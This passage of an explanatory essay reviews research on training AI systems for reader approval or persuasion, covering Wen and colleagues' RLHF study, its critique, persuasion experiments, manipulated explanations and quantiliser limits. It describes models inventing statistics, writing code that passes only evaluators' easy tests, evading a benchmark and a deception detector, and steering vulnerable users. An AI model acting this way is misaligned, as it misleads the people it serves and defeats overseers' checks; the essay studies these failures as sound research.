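Spot checks could easily miss this. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. The clues in the main experiment were fairly plain. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the model could also identify vulnerable users from subtler signs, though in some cases a little less reliably.

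### Safeguards that failed

The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on public tests. On one sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14. The model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13, so the benchmark did not detect its behaviour. A therapy-talk model trained with safety data mixed in scored 0.06, so a developer relying on this benchmark would have judged it the safest of the three.

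They also had GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from inventing bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. When the booking tool failed for a man who wanted a film festival pass and had mentioned that he was worried about subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested that he watch a trailer first. He would have discovered an invented booking when he got to the cinema, but he might never question this advice.

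For therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the bad conversations. The model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline ones that remained. Each was acceptable by itself, but they all pushed the model in the same direction.

No real users took part, so the experiment can't separate model error from reader error. The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward bad advice, and they set up action advice so that a user who takes the harmful step has a good experience. For example, a patient who skips a dose reports feeling wonderful, and the conversation ends before anything can go wrong. Anyone who couldn't see the error message would be pleased to hear that a booking had succeeded, so real users almost certainly share that weakness. We don't know how many people would reward encouragement to take heroin, although the 2% result means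 that the number need not be large.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. Ordinary users of a chat product reveal much more about themselves. The official would too, if the system kept notes on which explanations had reassured her before.

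## Do answers optimised this way mislead real people?

Simulated users can't show whether real people would fall for answers trained to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by training small models for approval and having people judge the answers, which took about 150 hours. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

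### Training for approval

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

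The researchers used three rewards, each in a separate round of training.

- *Verdicts.* For the passage questions, a reward model learned from people's judgements of whether similar arguments were right.
- *Preferences.* For the same questions, another reward model learned from choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.
- *Easy tests.* In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward therefore went to programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

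All three are approval targets. The easy-tests rule predicts evaluators' verdicts, so it functions as a reader model even though it isn't learned. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators.

The passage evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could read the passage as they worked. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

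| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves hardly improved. Wen and colleagues found that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the preference reward. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

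After the model was trained on verdicts, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Their error rate also rose by more than their approval rate, which counted "not sure" as a failure to approve. Since the share of correct answers barely changed, the evaluators must have approved fewer of the correct ones, by roughly ten percentage points if about half the answers were correct. They therefore got worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than just becoming more trusting.

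Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. The evaluators used their full three minutes on passages before and after training. On programs they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates went up for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. This time the answers improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. Because the reward depended only on the choice of answer, it did not make the arguments about the passages convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

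### How the wrong answers won approval

The passage model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. It became more plausible after training. In one case, the model made up economic figures to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and an evaluator approved the answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed conclusive. The trained model also picked real quotations that only appeared to support its answer, which could fool people who checked them against the passage.

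The trained model's arguments also became more consistent. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and when its reasoning confused cause and effect, the mistake was harder to see.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although it was never shown those tests. One such program passed four tests and left the evaluator completely certain that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on testing. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

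The programming result mostly reflects evaluators' mistakes. The reward correctly predicted that people would check programs with a few easy tests, and the model learned to write programs that pass easy tests. Because the reward matched the evaluators' habits so closely, some increase in false approval was to be expected. The experiment is still useful because it measured the size of that increase and showed that evaluators mostly didn't write harder tests, though they could have.

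A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity also failed on the programs from this experiment, doing little better than chance. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that works on planned deception may therefore miss answers that mislead only because training selected them.

### Did the set-up produce the result?

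At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the evaluators could check a few quotations at most. Because they had the same three minutes for the original model's answers, the time limit can't explain the increase in errors by itself, but it may well have made the increase larger. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability, so their result applies best to readers who, like the official, can check very little.

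A more serious objection concerns the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the experiment's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model received only the beginning of each passage, about 480 tokens. According to their fuller write-up, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models, which received none of the passage, could not check its argument against the text.

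In the rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Correctness could hardly have risen much under these conditions, so it is not very surprising that approval rose without it. The original paper did not mention that the passages had been cut.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for the preference reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked the model to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

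The critique also tested a version that kept the new model and instructions but left out the missing text again. Accuracy stayed near chance without falling. The critique treats this as the end of reward hacking, which it defines as rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition is too narrow for the question of whether people are misled. If reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the wrong answers may still be getting more persuasive, and the original fall in accuracy was tiny. The result is also hard to reconcile with the critique's claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since by its own definition the hacking stopped while the text was still missing.

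Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

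*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that training software often cuts long texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents. The critics answered that this design drew on earlier experiments in which judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

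The critics are right about ordinary training, where a developer would normally make sure that the model can see the text it has to answer questions about. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to commercial chatbots. But the experiment is still informative about a narrower case, in which the system can't find the answer and the reward model can't check the argument. Hard questions can create that situation even when the code has no faults. The criticism also only partly undermines the false-positive rates, because the evaluators had the passage and still approved more wrong answers than before.

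None of this shows what approval training does when the system already has the right answer, as in the dam case. Wen and colleagues also did not measure understanding. They would have counted it as a success if an evaluator approved a correct answer because of an invented quotation.

### Training for changes of opinion

In their political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded shifts in opinion rather than approval. Across three studies with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

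The reader model that selected the replies was a version of GPT-4o. It chose from at least 12 candidates per turn in one study and 20 in the next. Selection raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

For models trained by a commercial developer, one study found no gain and the next found a gain of 0.80 points, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reader model less to choose from. The candidate replies in each conversation also followed the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers expect that a wider choice would have produced a larger effect.

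There was no sign that the search had gone too far, but 12 or 20 candidates is a small search. The two sizes came from different studies with different models, so comparing them can't show where persuasion would peak.

### Selection, prompting and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several other things besides reply selection, and some of them cost far more accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
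|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies (Llama models) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 points |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 over a basic prompt | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

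The prompt in the third row, which asked for high-quality facts and evidence, beat prompts based on storytelling, moral values and careful listening. But with this prompt, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Asking for more evidence can evidently produce more false evidence. This happened without a reader model, so selection can't explain the worst losses of accuracy.

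The prompt to use facts probably made the model more persuasive by getting it to make more claims. That version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 otherwise. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

Reply selection relied less on this, adding only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, or 15%. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to selected replies, but the estimate suggests that the reader model mostly rewarded something else, perhaps better wording or a better choice of argument. The researchers did not identify what it was.

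It is also unclear how much the false claims contributed. Instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and across all conditions, false claims had no detectable effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The loss of accuracy therefore looks like a side effect.

An analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to strong selection. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, training, prompt and personal information would change opinions most. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. They also contained about four times as many claims. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, up from 0.9. This analysis also selects by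 predicted opinion change, but it chooses between whole set-ups, as a company does when deciding which chatbot to release. This reduced accuracy much more than choosing between replies from the same model did.

The accuracy figures come from a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for comparing conditions, but the ratings don't measure what participants believed afterwards. Changes in agreement don't measure this either, because most of the policies had no correct answer. A person could come away believing several false claims and holding an opinion they would have defended anyway, or believing true facts that gave a one-sided picture. Measuring the true score would have required asking participants factual questions before and after the conversation.

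### How persuasive are newer systems?

A later study by an overlapping team, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their aim was still to change people's views, but it came from the facts-and-evidence prompt instead of a trained reward, and no reader model selected their replies. The study therefore shows how persuasive candidate replies would be before any selection, but it can't show what optimisation adds.

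The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two studies. Among human persuaders, ordinary participants moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Debaters who then practised against the AI reached 9.7. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

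The AI lost this advantage when the researchers limited how much it could write. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Holding it to a similar length and speed cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Because speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, the separate effect of each is unknown. The result still suggests that limiting how much a system can write is worth testing as a safeguard.

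Persuasion also affected what people did with small sums of money. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6, participants gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. For a decision that takes a week, like the official's, the immediate effect matters more. The study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which is the important question for opinions that people form over years.

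The participants were also paid, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and did not know whether their partner was human. Outside a study, many people would leave such a conversation early or never start it.

Some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The total number of claims each group of persuaders made predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Judging only from correlations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

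Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims were. A developer who trained a system to raise readers' ratings of how much they had learned would still be using an approval target. To reward understanding, the developer would have to check what readers had learned.

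## Would a more accurate model of the reader remove the problem?

A reader model that made no mistakes would have prevented some of the failures described so far. It would not have rewarded the message "Mike has a hat", which left people guessing between two pictures. But it would still have given a high score to the invented statistics about open-access publishing, because a real evaluator found them conclusive. Whether better predictions help the reader depends on what the model is predicting.

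### The dam with perfect predictions

Suppose the official starts out undecided, and four texts would affect her as follows. The numbers are invented. The last column is the improvement in her Brier score over reading nothing, so a positive number means she ends up better informed.

| Text | Her rating out of 10 | Her belief that the dam is unsafe | Change in belief | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
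| Gauge memo | 6 | 70% | 20 points | +0.16 |
| Reassuring letter | 9 | 10% | 40 points | −0.56 |
| Photograph | 5 | 95% | 45 points | +0.25 |
| Empty document with a glossary | 2 | 50% | 0 points | 0 |

A reader model could be right about the first three texts but wrong about the empty document, predicting that the official will rate it 10 and finish it 99% sure that the dam is unsafe. The empty document would then score highest under every target, and she would learn nothing from it.

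If that one mistake is corrected, the photograph scores highest under an accuracy target, and the official's true score rises from 0 to 0.25. Because the predictions are now right and the answer is known, the proxy score equals the true score for every text, so there are no errors for a larger search to exploit.

Under an approval target, the optimiser chooses the letter, and her true score falls from 0 to −0.56. The model's mistake had protected her by leading the optimiser to choose a text that didn't affect her. Under a movement target, the optimiser chooses the photograph, and she ends up right only because the dam happens to be unsound. It would choose the same photograph if the dam were sound, and she would then be wrong.

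The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The official can't see inside the dam, so her reaction depends on the text and on what she already knows. She would react the same way to the same four texts if the dam were sound, and a perfect reader model would make the same predictions. Optimising for approval or movement would therefore select the same text for both dams. Only optimising for accuracy would select a different text, because only the accuracy score depends on the correct answer.

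In practice the texts would differ. A sound dam produces different gauge readings from an unsound one, an honest drafting system would write different memos about the two, and a reader who can check some of the claims will react differently to true and false ones. The reader's approval can therefore carry some information about the truth, and a better model of that approval may then help.

In the earlier illustration, with 1,000 drafts and a reader model whose errors vary as much as the quantity it predicts, the winning draft's real approval was about 2.3 standard deviations above average. A perfect model would raise this to 3.2. If the relation between approval and accuracy is linear with a correlation of 0.5, the winning draft's accuracy rises from about 1.2 standard deviations above average to 1.6. If the correlation is −0.2, its accuracy falls from about 0.5 below average to 0.6 below.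 Better predictions of approval therefore help readers who can judge the subject but harm readers who tend to approve of less accurate drafts. The assumption of a linear relation is optimistic, since the relation may not hold among the extreme texts that a large search finds.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

The perfect-model argument implies that a good model of people can be used against them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a small neural network on records of ordinary play to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then froze that network and trained a second system, the adversary, to push the network's choices in a given direction. Finally, they used the adversary on people.

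In one task, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. The adversary had to make the person prefer one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was likely to miss them.

People chose the target square 70% of the time, against the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The model of human choice had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the predicted effect carried over to people, although the adversary's training had involved no interaction with them. Every result people saw was genuine, but they were arguably misled by the results they didn't see, as the official would be by a letter that left out the gauge readings.

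Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a textbook learning rule that repeatedly adjusts its estimate of what each choice is worth. When they tried that adversary on the model of human choice, it achieved only 58.1%. Training against an inaccurate model of how people learn thus removed most of the adversary's power, as the argument predicts for a target that ignores the person's interests.

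In another task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by rearranging when the rare symbols appeared. The increase was small, but the adversary couldn't see people's responses or change how often each symbol appeared.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the partner decided how much to return. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the partner to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. When they trained it to make the two players' earnings equal, it used the same model of investors to narrow the gap. Both versions did slightly worse with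 people than in simulation.

These tasks are much simpler than persuading an official about a dam. A choice between two squares leaves little room for strange inputs, and Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small because they worried about failures in extreme situations that ordinary play had never produced. Where there is more room for such errors, exploits may transfer less well to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that images altered to fool machine vision also shift people's judgements, but far less than the machines'. Most of the effect on the machines comes from errors specific to them, and a small part comes from errors that people share.

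### The same model with different targets

The investment game suggests that the target matters more than the model. Li and Yin tested this with explanations in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). People saw an AI recommendation and scores that supposedly showed how much each piece of information had contributed to it, then made their own decision. The four tasks were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic.

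Li and Yin trained models to predict these decisions, then used the models to rewrite the scores to make people more likely to reach a chosen verdict. The new scores had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but they no longer described how the AI had reached it.

The chosen verdicts in the harmful version were discriminatory, such as a high income for every man and a low income for every woman. People who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks than people who saw ordinary ones. In the benign version, the chosen verdict came from a method that combined the AI's recommendation with people's own independent judgements and was generally more accurate than either. These explanations made people's decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, detecting toxic text, people were already right more than 80% of the time.

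Participants generally didn't notice anything odd, and rated the rewritten explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones, whether the purpose was harmful or benign. The models used to produce the rewrites predicted people's decisions correctly only 65% to 79% of the time, so a developer can't assume that a mediocre reader model is safe.

The benign version improved decisions by showing people a false account of the AI's reasoning. Like the photograph, it is manipulation under the working definition, but someone who judged the system only by its results would have no reason to object to it.

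### Is it help to overstate confidence?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, raise the same question with a single number. People answered a two-option question about a painting, a city photograph, a short text or a census record by moving a pointer along a scale that also showed how sure they were. They then saw advice on the same scale and could change their answer. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated.

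People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained one network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how far they would move. They then searched for the best way to display the AI's confidence, using the rule

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α|A| + β)),

where A is the logarithm of the odds that the AI really assigns to its answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. With α = 1 and β = 1, even a coin toss appears as 73% confidence. The search chose α and β to make people's predicted final answers match the known correct ones, so this is an accuracy target with a learned reader model.

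The best display was overconfident. In simulation, it raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the advice was 79% accurate. Real participants in the United States also became more accurate on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then tested it on new participants in Britain, where accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, or 5.2 overall. Each task had only 50 British participants, so the individual figures are rough, but the improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

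Vodrahalli and colleagues show that exaggeration can be the best policy even when the system predicts people perfectly. In their simplified example, a person adopts advice exactly if it is sufficiently more confident than she is, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose the evidence gives a 75% chance that the dam is unsafe. The official is 70% sure that it is safe, and follows advice only if its confidence exceeds hers by more than ten points. She ignores an honest "75%", but if the system says "81%", she adopts that figure.

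Under the logarithmic score from the trivia experiment, her expected loss is 0.99 if she keeps her own view and 0.57 if she adopts 81%. It would be 0.56 if she could be brought to believe exactly 75%. The exaggeration therefore gives her almost the same expected loss as the ideal, and a much lower one than honest advice that she ignores.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI "can mislead the user" and say that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They describe the inflated figure as a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. This description has some merit, since a doctor who knows that a patient dismisses moderate warnings may reasonably speak more forcefully. But the official asked how strong the evidence was and received a false answer that worked because she weighs advice badly. That makes it manipulation here, even though it brought her closer to the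 truth.

The benefit is also fragile. If the official learned that the system inflates its figures, she would presumably start to discount them, but the study was too short to test this. If she passed the 81% on to an engineer who takes probabilities literally, the engineer would be misled without benefiting. The display also exaggerates wrong advice as much as right advice. In simulation, the gain shrank to 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate. On open questions, where nobody knows how accurate the advice is, the same exaggeration could easily do harm.

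### Teaching students chosen by a model

Teaching has a longer history of optimising for how accurately people understand something. Since the 1960s, researchers have built models of how students learn, used them to choose each student's next exercise, and tested the results in lessons. They usually measure how much the student knows at the end, using tests with known answers.

The psychologist Richard Atkinson's 1972 experiment on German vocabulary was an early success. He modelled each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and gave students the word most likely to become permanently learned with one more practice. Students taught this way did 108% better than students who saw words in random order, while students who chose their own words did 53% better.

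The results since then are mixed. In 24 of 41 comparisons published by 2019, the model's choices helped significantly, at least for some students. Seventeen of those 24 compared the method only with weak alternatives, such as a random order of exercises. Results were worse in classrooms, where only three of 15 studies found a clear overall advantage and another four found one for some students.

Success depended heavily on the subject. For vocabulary and similar tasks, where each item is separate and psychologists have good theories of forgetting, the method outperformed the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies. Two of the remaining studies used a model that ignored forgetting, so reviews had no predicted benefit. For subjects such as fractions, where one topic builds on another, no study found a consistent advantage over reasonable alternatives. With an accuracy target, better predictions of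 the student generally led to better teaching, which fits the first half of the perfect-model argument.

It also shows how easily predicted gains can disappear. Several of the unsuccessful studies had used a single student model to predict an improvement, and the prediction was too optimistic. Checking against several models is safer but not sufficient. In one experiment, several student models all predicted that a new teaching policy would beat the old one, yet real students did about equally well with both. The students differed from those in the earlier data, and the exercises came in a different order. A reader model trained on one ministry's officials could fail in the same way with officials at another.

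### How well can current models predict a reader?

Language models are the obvious candidates for reader models because they can read any explanation and give an opinion as an imagined person, but they do poorly at predicting whether an argument will change a particular person's mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight language models to judge each reply separately.

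The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best of them, GPT-5.5, had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some models rejected too many arguments and others accepted too many. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change of mind in 37.6% of its judgements and missed a real one in 8%.

Some of this error is probably unavoidable. A person may ignore a good reply because they are tired, or forget to mark one that persuaded them, and the models had only one post from each person and no training on this task. But the errors followed patterns that an optimiser could use. People were more persuaded by replies that brought in new material and by assertive wording. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, and assertive wording made no detectable difference to their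 predictions. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A reader model with these biases would underestimate the effect of the photograph and overestimate the effect of a memo full of credentials.

The eight models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people, so polling several of them would fail to reveal some of their shared mistakes. Their answers also depended on the request. Every model became harder to persuade when the researchers asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer rather than to play the poster.

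Models seem somewhat better at predicting the responses of groups than of individuals. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility succeeded most often with people, at 57%, and the models also predicted the highest success rate for them, at 66%. The sample was designed so that half the replies had succeeded, so these rates aren't typical of the forum. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models reproduced some demographic groups' answers to ordinary opinion surveys well but badly misrepresented others. A developer therefore has a better chance of predicting which of two leaflets will persuade more people than of predicting what a particular official will think.

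Conversations are harder to simulate because beliefs change at each turn. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded people's beliefs throughout a dialogue and compared them with those of simulated people. Language models told only to play a person scored 64 for human-likeness, against a human reference of 80. A simulated person with an explicit record of its beliefs, which a Bayes net updated after each message, scored 81. This suggests much of the shortfall is fixable. It doesn't show that anyone can predict an individual that accurately, because a simulated person's beliefs can change in a lifelike way and still end up different from the official's.

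A large search can find persuasive messages even when the reader model predicts individuals poorly. Suppose the model's predictions correlate at only 0.2 with how far each message would really move someone, and both are normally distributed. Choosing the message it rates highest out of 12 would still produce a shift about 0.3 standard deviations above average, and choosing from 1,000 would produce one about 0.6 above. The reader model used by Hackenburg and colleagues made the Llama models measurably more persuasive with a search of the smaller size. With a more accurate model, the search would select fewer texts that exploit the model's mistakes and more that exploit the reader's.

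## Can limits on optimisation or a more cautious model prevent it?

A developer could keep the same target and either search less hard or distrust unusually high scores, instead of improving the reader model's predictions. Both have worked well against model error in experiments. They protect less reliably against reader error, because the result there depends on how often the drafts mislead people before selection.

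### Searching less

A best-of-n search is at most n times as likely to select a given answer as the original system is to write it, because the answer must appear among the n drafts to be selected. In the earlier illustration, where 1 draft in 500 was an exploit, best-of-10 would select an exploit at most 2% of the time, however much the reader model overrates exploits. Stopping reinforcement learning early works similarly, because it keeps the system's answers closer to the original ones.

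Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more efficient limit called a *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction *q* of answers instead of always taking the top one. With *q* = 0.1, the developer could draw 1,000 explanations of the dam, sort them by proxy score, and send the official one of the top 100 at random.

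Suppose the original system writes answer *a* with probability D(*a*), and the quantiliser selects it with probability Q(*a*). Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind Taylor's guarantee, which is that Q(*a*) is never more than D(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by any cost c(*a*) that is never negative, and adding up over all answers, gives

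expected cost = Σ Q(*a*) c(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ D(*a*) c(*a*).

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as sending the official an unselected draft. Harm can be measured by how much an explanation misinforms her, for whatever reason, so the bound covers both model error and reader error.

In the same illustration, a 0.1-quantiliser selects an exploit 2% of the time and has a mean true score of about 1.2, compared with −1.4 for best-of-1,000. Best-of-10 also selects an exploit 2% of the time, but its mean true score is only 1.0. This fits Taylor's result that quantilisers are the best strategies under this kind of limit on expected harm.

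The guarantee depends on the quality of the original drafts. If 1 draft in 20 is some version of the reassuring letter, and an approval target puts all of these in the top tenth, half of the quantiliser's choices will be reassuring letters. Ordinary drafts are probably far more likely to mislead real readers than to exploit flaws in the reader model, because people often write one-sided or overconfident text and language models learn from it.

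*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trustworthy starting distribution would come from. It warns that the developer can keep improving results by selecting more strictly until the method fails, possibly all at once. In the illustration, lowering *q* from 10% to 3% raises the mean true score from 1.2 to 1.4. At 0.5% the mean falls to 0.5, and at 0.2% every selected answer is an exploit.

Long conversations also weaken the bound. If a 0.1-quantiliser chooses each of ten replies, the limit on expected harm from the whole conversation is 10¹⁰ times the harm expected without optimisation, which is too high to be useful in practice. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

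Carey tested quantilisers on three computer games in which the proxy differed from the real goal. In one, a system rewarded for making a hopping robot lean forward learned to make it fall over. Quantilisers did better than full optimisation in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping game did substantially better, and quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

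### Penalising distance from the original answers

Reinforcement learning usually limits optimisation with a penalty, so the system maximises

average proxy score − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β keeps its answers closer to the original ones. This is closely related to using a small n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, in an idealised setting with long outputs, best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence.

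The penalty doesn't depend on why an answer is overrated, so it restrains the model from exploiting both kinds of error. But the model can exploit common errors with little movement. Raising the share of reassuring letters from 5% to 50% takes only 0.83 nats, compared with 2.4 nats to raise the share of 1-in-500 exploits to 50%.

A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed proxy scores, meaning here that the chance of a score above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. They proved that if such scores have a finite average, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some system reaches the target while staying within the limit.

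Suppose the chance that an original answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. A system that scores above 1,000 on one answer in 100, and otherwise answers as before, raises its average score by at least 10 or so. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 × log(0.01 ÷ 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.16 nats,

less than that of a best-of-2 search. If it instead scores above a million on one answer in 100,000, the average rises by at least the same amount for about 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed scores, getting one answer in 100 above 1,000 would take about 5,000 nats.

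Since nearly all of this system's answers are unchanged, the official gains almost nothing on average. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true score stays close to its original average if the KL divergence is close to zero and the true score has light tails. The proof doesn't assume that error and true score are independent. But they show only that such a system exists, and ordinary training may not find it.

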